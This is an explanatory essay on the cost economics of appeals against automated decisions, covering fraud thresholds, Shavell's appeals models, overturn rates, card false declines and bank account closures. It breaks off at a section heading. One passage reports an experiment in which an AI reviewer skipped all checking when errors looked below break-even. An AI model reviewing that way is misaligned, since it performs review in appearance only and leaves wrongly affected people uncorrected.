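# How the cost of correcting AI errors shapes whether organizations allow appeals

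## What a wrong decision costs, and when a second look pays

An automated adverse decision is one that software makes against someone. For example, a bank's fraud filter refuses a payment, a social network's classifier removes a post, a ride-hailing company's system locks a driver out of the app, or an insurer's program denies a claim. Organizations automate these decisions mainly because there are too many for people to make individually, and at that volume even a good system gets many wrong. Some organizations let the person affected ask for a second look, while others offer nothing, or a form that has no effect. Much of this difference depends on how much it costs to find an error, how much it costs to leave it uncorrected, and how much of each cost the organization bears.

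The *operator* is the organization that runs the decision system and pays for any second look. The *affected person* is the customer, user, worker, seller or claimant the decision goes against. A *review* is a second examination of a decision, by a person or another system, and an *appeal* is a review made at the affected person's request.

### Two errors and one threshold

A *false positive* is an adverse decision against someone who did nothing to warrant it, such as the honest traveller whose card stops working abroad. A *false negative* is a failure to act against someone who did warrant it. Most systems give each case a score and act when it passes a threshold. One can read the score as the probability that the person has done what the operator is looking for. If the operator raises the threshold, the system acts against fewer honest people but misses more fraudsters. Lowering it does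 the reverse. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, the operator can only choose its mix of errors.

Given the costs, finding the cheapest mix is easy. The textbook rule, which *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) restates, is to act whenever the probability exceeds

C_FP / (C_FN + C_FP)

where C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. (The rule needs honest probabilities. An overconfident model will put the threshold in the wrong place.) Say a missed fraudster costs the operator $200 and a wrongly blocked customer costs it $70. Then it should block anyone whose probability of fraud exceeds 70/270, or 26%. That is a low bar: the operator saves money by blocking some people who are probably innocent. If a wrongly blocked customer costs it only $30, the bar drops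 to 13%. Now suppose the block costs the customer $1,500, and the operator somehow had to count that loss as its own. The bar would jump to 88%.

An operator can also send doubtful cases to a person before it acts. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves that, if manual review has a fixed cost and never errs, the cheapest policy has two thresholds, with manual review between them and automatic decisions outside them. At $15 a review, the operator above would leave alone everyone who scores under 7.5% (15/200), block everyone over 79% (1 − 15/70), and send everyone in between to a reviewer. If the cost of a wrongly blocked customer fell to $30, the upper threshold would drop to 50%, and customers scoring between 50% and 79% would be blocked without review, though nothing about them had changed.

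### The operator's rule for one appeal

Suppose the decision has gone out and the affected person objects. The operator's expected gain from reviewing one appeal is

net gain = q·d·L − (1 − q)·e·H − c

Here q is the share of appeals that are justified, d is the chance that review finds the error, and L is what the operator loses if the error stands. Review therefore saves the operator an average of q·d·L per appeal. In the remaining 1 − q of appeals, the system's decision was correct. The reviewer wrongly reverses each of these decisions with probability e, and each wrongful reinstatement does the operator harm H. The operator also pays c to review each appeal.

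Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017) sets out a simpler economic model, in which human supervision of an algorithm is worthwhile only if the expected gain from correcting its errors exceeds the supervisors' cost. Supervisors in that model make no mistakes, so it has no equivalent of e·H. The example below shows why that omission matters.

Setting the net gain to zero gives the share of justified appeals at which the operator breaks even:

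q* = (c + e·H) / (d·L + e·H)

Below q*, the operator is better off ignoring appeals. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers some experimental evidence of a reviewer that behaves this way. An AI model reviewed drafts written by another AI. A full check took nine lookups at a stated 3 minutes each, and a missed error lost 10 hours, so checking every line saved time only when the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the model checked either nothing or everything in almost every review, and it switched near the break-even point. The experiment covers one model and does not directly show how people behave. Still, it is a reason to worry that an AI reviewer given an operator's figures for checking time and error losses may check nothing when the error rate is below break-even.

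### Replaceability

L deserves a closer look, because it is where the affected person's value to the operator comes in. It has three parts:

L = (earnings per month × months until a replacement arrives) + cost of finding the replacement + expected penalties and bad publicity

*Replaceability* is how quickly and cheaply the operator can make up for losing someone, and it affects every part of L except the penalties and publicity. Suppose a customer brings in $10 a month, and the operator expects $15 of penalties and bad press from wrongly losing her (say a 1% chance of a $1,500 problem). If replacing her takes three months and $25 of advertising, L is $70. If it takes two weeks and $10, L is $30, even though the error harms her just as much.

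This breakdown is a way of sorting costs rather than an empirical finding, and the size of each part in a given trade has to come from the cases. Where there is a waiting list, lost earnings and search costs are close to zero, so only penalties and publicity can give the operator a reason to correct errors. The copyright takedown experiment described later introduced such a penalty by charging platforms for wrong removals.

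L can even be negative. An insurer that wrongly denies a $2,000 claim keeps $2,000. Unless the customer leaves, a regulator steps in or the press notices, the error is profitable, and the insurer won't want to find it however cheap review becomes.

### A worked example

A hypothetical operator flags and closes 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly. The owners of half of those 100 accounts appeal. The owners of 10% of the other 900 also appeal, because appealing takes little effort. That makes 140 appeals, of which 50 are justified (q = 36%). We assume throughout that the reviewer wrongly grants 5% of unjustified appeals (e = 5%) and that each wrong reinstatement costs the operator $200 (H).

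| What the operator reviews | L | c | d | Errors corrected | Operator's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 140 appeals, by people | $70 | $15 | 1 | 50 | +$500 |
| All 1,000 accounts, by people | $70 | $15 | 1 | 100 | −$17,000 |
| 140 appeals, by people | $30 | $15 | 1 | 50 | −$1,500 |
| 140 appeals, automated | $30 | $0.50 | 1 | 50 | +$530 |
| 140 appeals, automated | $30 | $0.50 | 0.5 | 25 | −$220 |

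In the top row, 50 corrections save $3,500. An expected 4.5 wrong reinstatements cost $900, and 140 reviews cost $2,100. That leaves $500.

Reviewing all 1,000 accounts corrects twice as many errors but loses $17,000, because only 10% of the accounts are errors, below the 31% needed to break even. Even if automation cut the cost to $0.50 a review, the operator would still lose $2,500, because a reviewer who is wrong about 5% of the other 900 accounts lets 45 of them back in.

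When the affected people become easier to replace and L falls to $30, the operator loses $1,500 on the same 140 appeals, so it would save that amount by shutting down its appeals channel. If each correction is worth $1,500 to the person who gets it, the shutdown would cost 50 innocent people a total of $75,000.

Automated review turns that loss into a gain of $530 if it finds every error, but the operator loses $220 if it finds only half. The reviews now cost $70 in total, so nearly all of the cost comes from the $900 of wrong reinstatements. An automated reviewer that rejected almost every appeal, finding one error in ten and never reinstating anyone wrongly, would correct only five accounts and still earn the operator $80, so an appeals channel can pay for itself while being close to useless to the people who rely on it.

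### How far the costs have fallen, and for which cases

Fifty cents is a plausible price. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), human reviewers cost between $4.17 and $4.47 per legal invoice, while the most expensive language model cost $0.13. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) also found that every model it tested was much cheaper than human review of videos. However, both papers compare routine first checks, and appeals are harder.

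How hard an appeal is to review depends on who is right. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals at an e-commerce company, of which 19 ended in a reversal. The reversals took 4.89 investigative steps on average, against 2.00 for the other cases. The sample is tiny, but the direction makes sense, because a reviewer can confirm a decision from the file that produced it, whereas overturning one usually requires finding something the file lacks. If so, when an operator caps the time per case to save money, justified appeals will be the first to fail, and d will fall along with c.

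Human review can also be expensive relative to the stakes. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of when automated moderation should pass a case to a person, assumes in its model that human review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, and tests values from 0.4 to 0.9. If 0.64 is about right for some operator, even a perfect reviewer is worth the cost only when at least 64% of appeals are justified, which is a high threshold. *The Checking Problem* (2026) reaches a similar view of AI in regulated firms, where whether a tool pays at full review depends on the cost of checking relative to the cost of deciding. In judgement-heavy work, the two costs are nearly the same.

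The assumption that d equals 1 is generous too. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports experiments in which participants judged legal cases from testimonies, with support from an AI. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its assessment before judging were less accurate than those who judged first. A reviewer who sees the system's verdict on opening an appeal is in the same position as the less accurate group. Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided would cost the operator almost nothing.

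### Why appeals find errors cheaply

Reviewing 140 accounts was worth the cost, while reviewing 1,000 was not, because the wrongly flagged people appealed five times as often as the others. The same idea is central to *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995), which is about courts. A losing litigant often has information about whether the court made a mistake. If the people with real grievances are the ones who appeal, the higher court can correct many errors while hearing few cases. That may be a better use of money than more careful trials, which raise the cost of every case. It also explains why the losing party, rather than the higher court, starts the appeal.

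For the sorting to be perfect, an appeal must be worth its cost to people who suffered an error and not to anyone else. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) shows that a fee or subsidy can achieve this as long as an appeal is worth more to someone who suffered an error than to someone who did not. If appealing is so cheap that everyone does it, a fee will deter the people without a case, and if it is so expensive that nobody does, a subsidy will bring in the people with one.

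That condition can fail with operators. An honest person in the example expects $1,500 from an appeal. A fraudster has only a 5% chance of success, so he expects $100 from appealing over an account worth $2,000 to him, and a modest fee would deter him. A professional who could extract $40,000 from the account expects $2,000 at the same odds, so any fee high enough to deter him would also deter the honest person.

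The reply answered two objections from Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*. The first was that Shavell let litigants choose whether to appeal but took the cases arriving at trial as given, which understates the benefit of better trial courts and so overstates the value of appeals. The second was that Shavell's judges behave like automatons. If only wronged people appeal, a judge who understands this will reverse every time without reading the file, because the appeal itself proves the error. But then everyone who lost will appeal, and appeals will no longer separate the wronged from the other losers. Schwartz doubted that the resulting game had an equilibrium.

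Shavell responded that judges decide based on what happened at trial and may not treat the fact of an appeal as evidence. The teachers of civil procedure he consulted agreed that a judge who cited the appeal would look unseemly and might commit reversible error. Schwartz had anticipated this response and objected that a rational judge would not follow a rule telling judges to ignore what they know.

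For private operators, Schwartz's point about trial courts seems stronger. An operator sets its own threshold, so it can often prevent errors instead of reviewing them, and anyone assessing its appeals should ask why it hasn't. The point about inference applies in a different form. Only 36% of the appeals in the example are justified, so nobody would reverse a decision without examining the case, but a reviewer might well reject an appeal that way, reasoning that most of these people are guilty. No code of procedure prevents this.

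The sorting is also fragile. If 110 of the 900 correctly flagged people appeal instead of 90, the operator's $500 disappears. Sorting also fails if wrongly flagged people don't appeal. *The Economics of Appeals* (Hylton and Kim, 2026) models a litigant's incentive to appeal, taking into account what the existing judgment is worth to each party. In the model, plaintiffs in civil cases are reluctant to appeal and defendants are inclined to. If the parties are pessimistic enough about their chances, appeals do little to correct errors or discipline judges.

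Pessimism can deter people from appealing even when they have little left to lose, as when their account is already closed. In a survey of 1,340 American adults for *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024), patients who underestimated how often insurance appeals succeed were less likely to appeal their own denials. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* found that only about half of those with a denial contested it, and that others doubted that they had the right to or that it would help. If only 20 of the 100 wrongly flagged people in the example appealed, the operator would lose $1,150 on its appeals even at L = $70. So an operator that treats appeals badly may discourage people with good cases from appealing, which would then make appeals seem not worth reading.

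### The threat of reversal

The rule for one appeal leaves out the benefit of better initial decisions. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, considers a decision-maker who wants to depart from the correct decision but knows that the loser can appeal at a cost. The decision-maker will depart only as far as possible without making an appeal worthwhile for the loser. In the basic model, decisions improve even though nobody appeals. Random checks can discipline decision-makers in the same way, but only if someone carries them out and pays for them. Shavell notes that the same reasoning applies to decisions inside firms, such as a supervisor's refusal to promote an employee.

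The threat of reversal affects an automated system only through the people who set its threshold, and only if reversals have bad consequences for them. Shavell also shows that when only one side can appeal, the threat disciplines only the decisions that go against that side. For example, a fraudster whom the system misses will not appeal. Appeals therefore push an operator towards leniency, which may or may not improve the system's decisions. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) raises a similar concern in a study of tennis officials after the arrival of Hawk-Eye, the ball-tracking system to which players can appeal a line call. People who know that review will expose certain mistakes may avoid those mistakes by making others instead, so the value of review includes the change in first decisions, for better or worse.

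### Private and social value

*On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) gives an example in which litigants appeal too often because they bear only part of the cost. A reversal is worth $250,000, and an appeal costs the appellant $40,000, the opposing party $30,000 and the court $30,000. The appellant will appeal whenever the chance of reversal exceeds 16%, since 16% of $250,000 is $40,000. But the appeal is worthwhile for society only if that chance exceeds 40%, where the expected benefit covers the full $100,000.

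The more serious distortion with operators is that they tend to hear too few appeals, because the party that pays for the review also decides whether there will be one. At L = $30 and $15 a review, the operator in the worked example wants to hear appeals only if at least 62.5% are justified. If we count the $1,500 that a correction is worth to the affected person, but not the person's own time, the break-even share falls to 1.6%. Even reviewing all 1,000 accounts would then have a net benefit of $129,000. Shavell observes that an appeals court might similarly turn down too many cases if it puts too much weight on its own time and resources.

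Shavell proposes fees and rewards. An appellant who ignores other people's costs should pay a fee equal to those costs. One who gains less from a reversal than society does should receive the difference as a reward, and similar corrections could in principle apply to the appeals court. For an operator, the equivalent would be a $1,500 charge for each uncorrected error, which would raise L from $30 to $1,530. Shavell is rightly cautious about whether authorities would have the information to set such amounts, since a regulator would not automatically know L.

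The same article suggests keeping costs down by letting appellants ask for a preliminary look before a full appeal. In its example, the preliminary look costs $20,000 and the full appeal costs $100,000. The best policy is then to drop cases with less than a 23% chance of reversal, give a preliminary look to those between 23% and 69%, and send the rest straight to a full appeal. An operator could do the same with a cheap automated screen followed by a human reviewer, although some operators now let AI systems decide the appeal outright.

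### Human reviewers only on appeal

*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying the court model to AI decisions, mainly in medicine. A person would review an output only when someone appeals, instead of validating every one. This saves scarce expertise and brings in facts that the system never had. For example, an algorithm that ranks kidney patients may sensibly count the distance between donor and recipient, but a human reviewer can see that Hawaii is so remote that a patient there needs different treatment. Reviewing only on appeal also keeps people out of the initial decision, which they can make worse because their judgment is often less reliable than an algorithm's.

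Some people appeal more readily than others, and not only because they have better cases. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* raises this as an objection to appeals, using the exam grades that algorithms predicted in 2020. Wealthier families are better placed to challenge a disappointing grade. If many of them challenge correct grades and a fallible human changes those grades, appeals could add more errors than they remove and leave the remaining errors concentrated among people who never complained. The essay argues that mandatory audits of the whole system would be better.

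The evidence on who appeals mostly supports the objection. McLaughlin's *Analyzing Property Tax Appeals for Systemic Bias* (2021) found that owners of more expensive homes in Durham County generally appealed their tax valuations at higher rates. Equitable Growth's *Misvaluations in local property tax assessments*, which covers 3.5 million appeals in Cook County, Illinois, found that within the same neighbourhood, Black and Hispanic owners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win, and got smaller reductions when they won. The Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It* reports that a patient earning $25,000 a year is 9 percentage points less likely to appeal a denial than one earning $100,000. Just over half of the patients who appealed won.

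This evidence shows who gets left out when appeals are allowed. It doesn't show that appeals raise the total number of errors, which would require many wrong reversals. Under its rule, the operator has no reason to care who is left out. Suppose that 50 of the 100 wrongly flagged people are well off and 70% of them appeal, while only 30% of the 50 poorer people do. The operator still receives 50 justified appeals and gains its $500, but 15 errors remain among the well-off people and 35 among the poorer people.

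Cohen and colleagues anticipate part of the problem and suggest free "appeal assistants", modeled on public defenders, and perhaps a payment to people who win. They also float flat fees and discretionary review to deter weak appeals, but these would have the opposite effect, since a fee that is trivial to one person is a week's food to another. Audits reach people who never appeal, but checking accounts one by one loses money for the operator in the example, so the case for an audit has to rest on what it reveals about the system.

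### Why the overturn rate does not reveal the error rate

The *appeal rate* is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, and the *overturn rate* is the share of appealed decisions that the operator reverses. (Usage varies, and some platforms divide by all decisions.) It is tempting to read a high overturn rate as proof of a bad system. In the worked example the operator reverses 39% of appealed decisions, counting its wrong reinstatements, yet only 10% of its adverse decisions were errors. Here are three operators, each with 1,000 flagged accounts and a reviewer of the same quality (d = 1, e = 5%):

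| Share of flagged accounts that are errors | Wrongly flagged people who appeal | Correctly flagged people who appeal | Total appeals | Overturn rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 100% | 3.7% | 56 | 39% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 140 | 39% |
| 30% | 13% | 10% | 109 | 39% |

The operator in the bottom row makes fifteen times as many errors as the one in the top row, but both have the same overturn rate. That rate depends on who appeals as well as on who was wronged, and an outsider can't see either.

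*Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, says that a high overturn rate can come from an effective appeals process or from many mistakes, and a low one from good decisions or from users who have given up. Meta's *Appealed content* (2022) cautions that the number of appeals does not indicate accuracy, and adds that the company may not review every appeal in busy periods. Court appeals are also hard to interpret. *Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux?* (Eisenberg and Heise, 2015) notes that defendants fare better than plaintiffs on appeal, and one possible explanation is selection in who appeals.

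Measuring the error rate requires rechecking a random sample of adverse decisions, including the ones nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate a true rate of 10% to within about three percentage points. At $15 a review, that costs $6,000, twelve times what the operator in the example earns from its appeals, so operators probably won't volunteer to do it.

False negatives are harder still to find, because they are scattered among all the cases the system left alone. *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) examines the European Union's requirement that platforms report the "accuracy" of automated moderation. Accuracy in the literal sense is nearly useless here, because if 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, a system that removes nothing is 99.9% accurate. The paper recommends reporting both precision,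 the share of removals that were correct, and recall, the share of violations that the system caught. Estimating recall from a plain random sample can require an enormous amount of labelling. The paper's simulations show that stratified sampling, which uses a classifier's scores to guide which posts to label, can reduce that amount.

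## Card payments refused as suspected fraud

Two operators can refuse an online card payment, and each loses something different when it wrongly refuses one. This complicates what should be a favourable case for the idea that operators correct errors when losing a customer is expensive, since a wrongly refused shopper can use another card or go to another shop within seconds.

### Two filters for one payment

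The merchant's fraud filter scores the order first. If the order passes, it goes to the *issuer*, the bank that gave the customer the card, which runs its own filter and approves or refuses the payment. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud*, which covers 2016 to 2018, describes a third step for doubtful orders. An employee reviews them only after the bank has approved the payment, so that the merchant doesn't pay for reviews of orders the bank has already refused.

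If the buyer was a thief, the real cardholder later disputes the payment and the bank refunds it. In a physical shop, the bank absorbs the loss. Online, it usually takes the money back from the merchant (a *chargeback*) and adds a fee, and the merchant also loses the goods. Although banks bear less of the loss online, Microsoft reports that they approved only 84% of online payments, against 96% in shops. Its explanation is that fraud on a card can put the cardholder off using it, even when someone else pays for the fraud.

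### How liability moves the thresholds

For example, a merchant that sells goods for $200 that cost it $140 earns $60 on the order. Wrongly refusing the order costs the merchant that $60, while accepting a fraudulent one costs it $160, which is the $140 for the goods plus a $20 chargeback fee. Under the threshold rule, the merchant should refuse the order if the probability of fraud exceeds 60/220, or about 27%.

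A wrong refusal costs the issuer much less. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, used data from the Spanish bank BBVA and counted only the lost interchange, the fee an issuer collects on each sale. They put it at 1.75% of the sale and assumed that half of the refused sales would go through at a second attempt. On the $200 order, the expected loss is therefore $1.75. An issuer that had to refund any fraud in full should refuse the order if the probability of fraud is above 0.9%. If the merchant bears the fraud and the issuer's only cost is, say, $10 of paperwork, the threshold rises to 15%.

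A merchant can shift this liability with 3-D Secure, a protocol through which the issuer checks the buyer's identity during checkout. Visa's *Helping to maximize merchant success through authorization and fraud prevention* (2025) explains that the issuer then bears the loss if the payment is fraudulent. This gives the merchant a reason to accept almost every payment and the issuer a reason to be far stricter, although the check also makes the remaining payments safer.

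Merchants still have a reason to stop fraud even when others would bear the loss. In Microsoft's data, a one-point fall in the chargeback rate was associated with a rise of about 15 points in the share of its payments that banks approved. This correlation comes from one company, but banks plausibly learn which merchants send them fraud and then refuse more of those merchants' honest customers too.

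So when an issuer wrongly refuses the $200 order, it expects to lose $1.75, while the merchant may lose $60. In the BBVA study, a similarly small loss per wrong refusal meant the bank could save money by refusing more honest payments. The bank's existing system wrongly flagged 289,124 of 1.85 million test payments, at a cost to the bank of about €1.10 each, and only 12% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. (The test used cards with a history of fraud, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary cards.) A new model cut the wrong flags to 53,592 but missed some expensive frauds. When the researchers retuned it to give more weight to large payments, wrong flags rose to 133,254, about two and a half times as many, but the total cost to the bank fell from €678,000 to €255,000.

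### One order, four choices

Microsoft's system compares the expected profit from approving, refusing and reviewing each order. In this example, the bank has approved the $200 order and the merchant puts the probability of fraud at 20%. A manual review costs $10, within the $3 to $20 that Microsoft reports. We assume the reviewer passes 95% of honest buyers and catches 80% of thieves. The merchant could instead ask for extra authentication. We assume this costs nothing to run, loses 10% of honest buyers and stops 95% of thieves. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a $200 order with a margin of only $10.

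| Merchant's choice | Expected profit, $60 margin | Expected profit, $10 margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | +$16.00 | −$34.00 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Manual review | +$29.20 | −$10.80 |
| Extra authentication | +$41.60 | +$5.10 |

Without the authentication option, the merchant would review the first order and refuse the second outright, even though both buyers are equally likely to be honest. Authentication costs so little that it is worth offering to both buyers.

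The table, like Microsoft's formula for a single order, values a refusal at zero, so it doesn't count the profit lost when an honest customer never comes back. If each honest customer would bring in another $100 of profit later, and a quarter of those refused never return, refusing the low-margin order costs the merchant $20 on average, while reviewing it costs $11.80. Review is then the better of the two, but a merchant can tell this only if it knows roughly how many refused customers leave.

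### Corrections that take seconds

The cheap corrections mostly rely on something that the real cardholder can easily supply and a thief with a stolen card number usually can't. The simplest is a message asking whether the cardholder made the payment. In American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines*, a manager at the payments company Fiserv describes a version for slightly risky payments, in which the issuer approves the payment first and checks with the cardholder afterwards.

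European issuers can also refuse a payment but let the merchant resubmit it for authentication through 3-D Secure. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, the French payment-security observatory, describes this "soft decline" in its report for 2021. Many payments are exempt from strong authentication, including some that are small or fit the cardholder's habits. The exempted payments seem to be the less risky ones. According to the Observatoire's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), fraud on domestic payments that went through 3-D Secure without strong authentication was 0.03% of their value, half the rate for those with strong authentication.

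Another check is to have the buyer scan the physical card with a phone. Abi Din, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Doing good by fighting fraud*, report that of 12,474 flagged payments, 7,612 passed such a scan, and only 12 of those led to a chargeback. Blocking all the flagged payments would have turned away thousands of apparently honest buyers.

These checks serve as an appeal and work better than a form and a queue would. Nobody has to write a statement or argue about the filter's reasons, the review costs almost nothing, and it happens while the sale can still be saved. The checks also separate the innocent from the guilty, as Shavell wanted appeal fees to do, because most innocent people can pass them easily and most guilty people find it hard.

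Some honest people still fail card scans. An earlier scanner that Abi Din and colleagues measured read the card on 89% of iPhones but on only 32% of the slowest Android phones. Those slow phones made up only 4% of the devices, so an app could recover most of its wrongly flagged customers while shutting out many people with cheap phones. Retries have limits too. Visa advises merchants to wait a reasonable time before retrying a payment that failed for lack of funds, and never to retry one on a card reported lost or stolen. Visa Acceptance Solutions' *How signal quality drives acceptance* warns that repeated blind retries can make an honest customer look suspicious.

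Thieves also adapt, for instance by phoning cardholders and talking them into approving a payment. A confirmation message does little to stop this, because the real cardholder confirms. The Observatoire estimates this kind of fraud by adding up fraud on strongly authenticated card payments and online bank transfers. The total reached €516 million in 2025, including €140 million in card payments.

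Merchants still review uncertain orders by hand, but the share they review is falling. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) is based on a survey of 1,278 merchant professionals, run with a trade association. Merchants said they screened 21% of orders by hand, down from 25% in 2024, and refused 18% of the orders they screened. The share naming lower operating costs as their top priority in fraud management rose from 10% to 29% over the same period.

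### What anyone has measured

When a payment is refused, nobody finds out whether it would have been honest, so a mistaken refusal leaves no record like the chargeback that follows a missed fraud, with its amount and date. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, faced this problem at eBay, where their training data included 3.91 million blocked payments with no known outcome. They used a newer risk model to score those payments, which is a sensible substitute but still a guess. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests another substitute and acknowledges that it does not identify which individual blocked payments were honest.

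Payments with known outcomes show how hard it is to separate fraudulent payments from honest ones. In the eBay test, using the existing production score to catch 90% of fraud by value would have blocked $2.34 of honest payments for every $1 of fraud. The new model reduced that to $1.78. These figures come from test thresholds, so they do not show how much eBay wrongly refuses in practice.

Official statistics are more precise about fraud. The Observatoire puts fraud on online payments with French cards at 0.124% of their value in 2025, half the 2020 rate. That is an improvement, but the rate alone doesn't show whether issuers and merchants got better at recognizing thieves or simply refused more people.

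The evidence on customers who leave is weaker still. According to Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024), customers refused more than three times on a card are 2.5 times less likely to use it again. But this covers refusals of every kind, and the most common reason for refusal is a lack of funds, so some of those customers may have stopped using the card because they had no money. *Overcoming False Positives* (Marchini and Van Dyke, 2015) found that 32% of refused cardholders said they had stopped shopping with the merchant, and another 26% had cut back. Javelin, which ran the research, reports that 39% said they had abandoned the card. Annoyed customers may well overstate how much they changed their habits, and the research had no comparison group of similar customers whose payments went through.

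### Where the industry totals come from

The payments industry, which calls a wrong refusal a *false decline*, also uses much larger numbers. Marchini and Van Dyke produced an early estimate of $118 billion a year for the United States. They surveyed 3,200 consumers online in November 2014 and scaled up the results using census data and Javelin's own sales forecasts. Riskified, which sells fraud tools to merchants, sponsored the work. The figure is the total value of refused payments, so it presumably includes purchases customers then completed with another card. Survey estimates like this are also unstable. Javelin's first survey found that 15% of cardholders had a payment wrongly refused in a year, while Javelin's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* put the share of consumers affected in 2017 at 6.7%.

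The $213 billion worldwide figure for 2025 appears in van Wezel and Shipper's *The Smart Approval Advantage*, a report from the research firm Datos Insights based on interviews with issuers and card processors. The report's public summary describes the total as a problem for issuers but doesn't show how it was calculated. *False Declines*, from SEON, another seller of fraud tools, repeats the number without a source and describes it as a loss to merchants.

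The $213 billion can hardly be income that issuers lost. On the BBVA study's assumptions, issuers would lose about $1.9 billion in fees if $213 billion of payments were wrongly refused. The payment-technology vendor BPC, in The Green Sheet's *News From the Wire* (2026), models the average issuer's loss at $160,000 a year. At that rate, it would take 1.3 million issuers to lose $213 billion.

The $443 billion figure is less precise. The American bank PNC credits it to the payment firm Nomupay, and Visa Acceptance Solutions repeats it in its marketing. PNC's definition of a false decline includes payments that fail because the card details are out of date, which has nothing to do with suspected fraud. PNC also says the total is nearly 70 times the losses from actual fraud, while SEON's figures imply a ratio of about four.

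The trade publication PYMNTS gives a similar estimate, $430 billion, and says that issuers wrongly refuse about 15% of legitimate online payments. But Visa Acceptance Solutions puts the approval rate for payments without the card present at 92%. That leaves only 8% for refusals of every kind, including those for empty accounts, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or describe a different set of payments.

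Even an accurate total would be hard to interpret, because a sale that one merchant loses often goes to another. Oxford Economics' *Black Boxes and Paradoxes* (2020), produced with the payment firm Checkout.com, put merchants' losses at $20.3 billion in a year, but $12.7 billion of that went to competitors and so was not a loss to merchants as a whole. The industry totals are reasonable evidence that wrong refusals are common, but they can't support the popular claim that refusals cost more than fraud, because they count the full price of a sale when the merchant loses only its margin. An operator also can't use them to work out how much a refused customer was worth.

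### Losing customers without noticing

Merchants do correct many of these errors, and Microsoft reports cutting its wrongful refusals by 1.38 percentage points of purchase value in two years. But the profit from the immediate sale may be enough to explain this. In the worked order, extra authentication pays for itself even if no refused customer leaves for good. The case is therefore better evidence that operators correct errors when doing so costs almost nothing and brings immediate profit than that they correct them for fear of losing customers.

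Card issuers lose little on any one sale, so they are a better test of whether companies fear losing customers. They do seem to worry about it. Microsoft found that banks wanted to approve more honest payments, partly because shoppers stop using a card after several refusals. But issuers may not give every customer the same attention. Aite Group's *Combating False Declines Through Customer Engagement* (2017) found that higher-income customers were more inclined to leave their bank after a wrong refusal, and van Wezel and Shipper recommend tailored rules for "premium segments". This is what we would expect if issuers took the most care with the customers who are most expensive to lose.

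The incentive fails when the operator doesn't know how much it is losing. Wedge and colleagues' figure of €1.10 per wrong refusal excludes the loss from customers who leave, which they left for later work. If many customers leave, a bank that sets its threshold by that figure will refuse too many people. The bank could measure this loss by approving a random half of the payments just above its threshold and comparing how much the approved and refused customers spend over the following year. The refused payments in the BBVA data averaged about €126. If 12% of the approved payments were fraudulent and of that size, approving 1,000 payments would let through about €15,000 of fraud, a small cost for a large bank.

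## Bank accounts closed over suspected financial crime

A bank can have less reason to check its decision to close an account than its decision about a single card payment, even though closing the account ends the whole relationship. If the bank doubts a payment, it can text the customer to ask about it. If it suspects the customer of laundering money, telling them so may be a crime. The bank also risks a regulator's fine if it fails to act against a guilty customer, while an innocent customer with an ordinary account may earn it very little.

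British banks and other financial firms ended 453,230 customer relationships for financial-crime reasons in 2024/25, according to *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) by the Financial Conduct Authority, the industry's regulator. That was ten times the 2016/17 total, though some of the rise may be due to changes in which firms file the return.

### From alert to closure

Banks have to monitor transactions for signs of money laundering, and software does most of this monitoring. It checks each account's activity against fixed rules and the customer's usual behaviour. It might raise an alert if cash deposits far exceed the customer's stated salary, or if money arrives and leaves within an hour. An analyst dismisses the alert if the account's history explains the activity. Otherwise an investigator looks further and may ask the customer where the money came from.

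Staff who still suspect laundering must report it to the National Crime Agency. Under English law, suspicion requires only a possibility that is more than fanciful. A bank can commit an offence by moving money it suspects is criminal, so it usually freezes the money and asks the agency for consent to proceed. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it refuses, the freeze continues for another 31 days, and a court can extend it further.

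Closing the account is a separate decision, and the law mostly leaves it to the bank. The FCA has noted that the UK has no universal right to a bank account and that firms may decide on commercial and risk grounds (Mortgage Solutions, *Farage-inspired de-banking review reveals zero accounts closed solely due to political beliefs*, 2023).

Most alerts are likely to be false because launderers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's million accounts belong to launderers. If the bank's software flags 80% of the launderers and only 1% of everyone else, it produces 800 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so 93% of its alerts are false. The figure usually quoted in the industry is also above 90%.

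That figure is hard to check. An analyst who dismisses an alert may have accepted a wrong explanation for it, and banks often never learn whether the customers they report were guilty. The FCA's return counts the relationships that firms ended but does not show how many of those decisions were mistakes. The FCA also does not routinely collect the total number of accounts that banks close.

### When closing is cheaper than investigating

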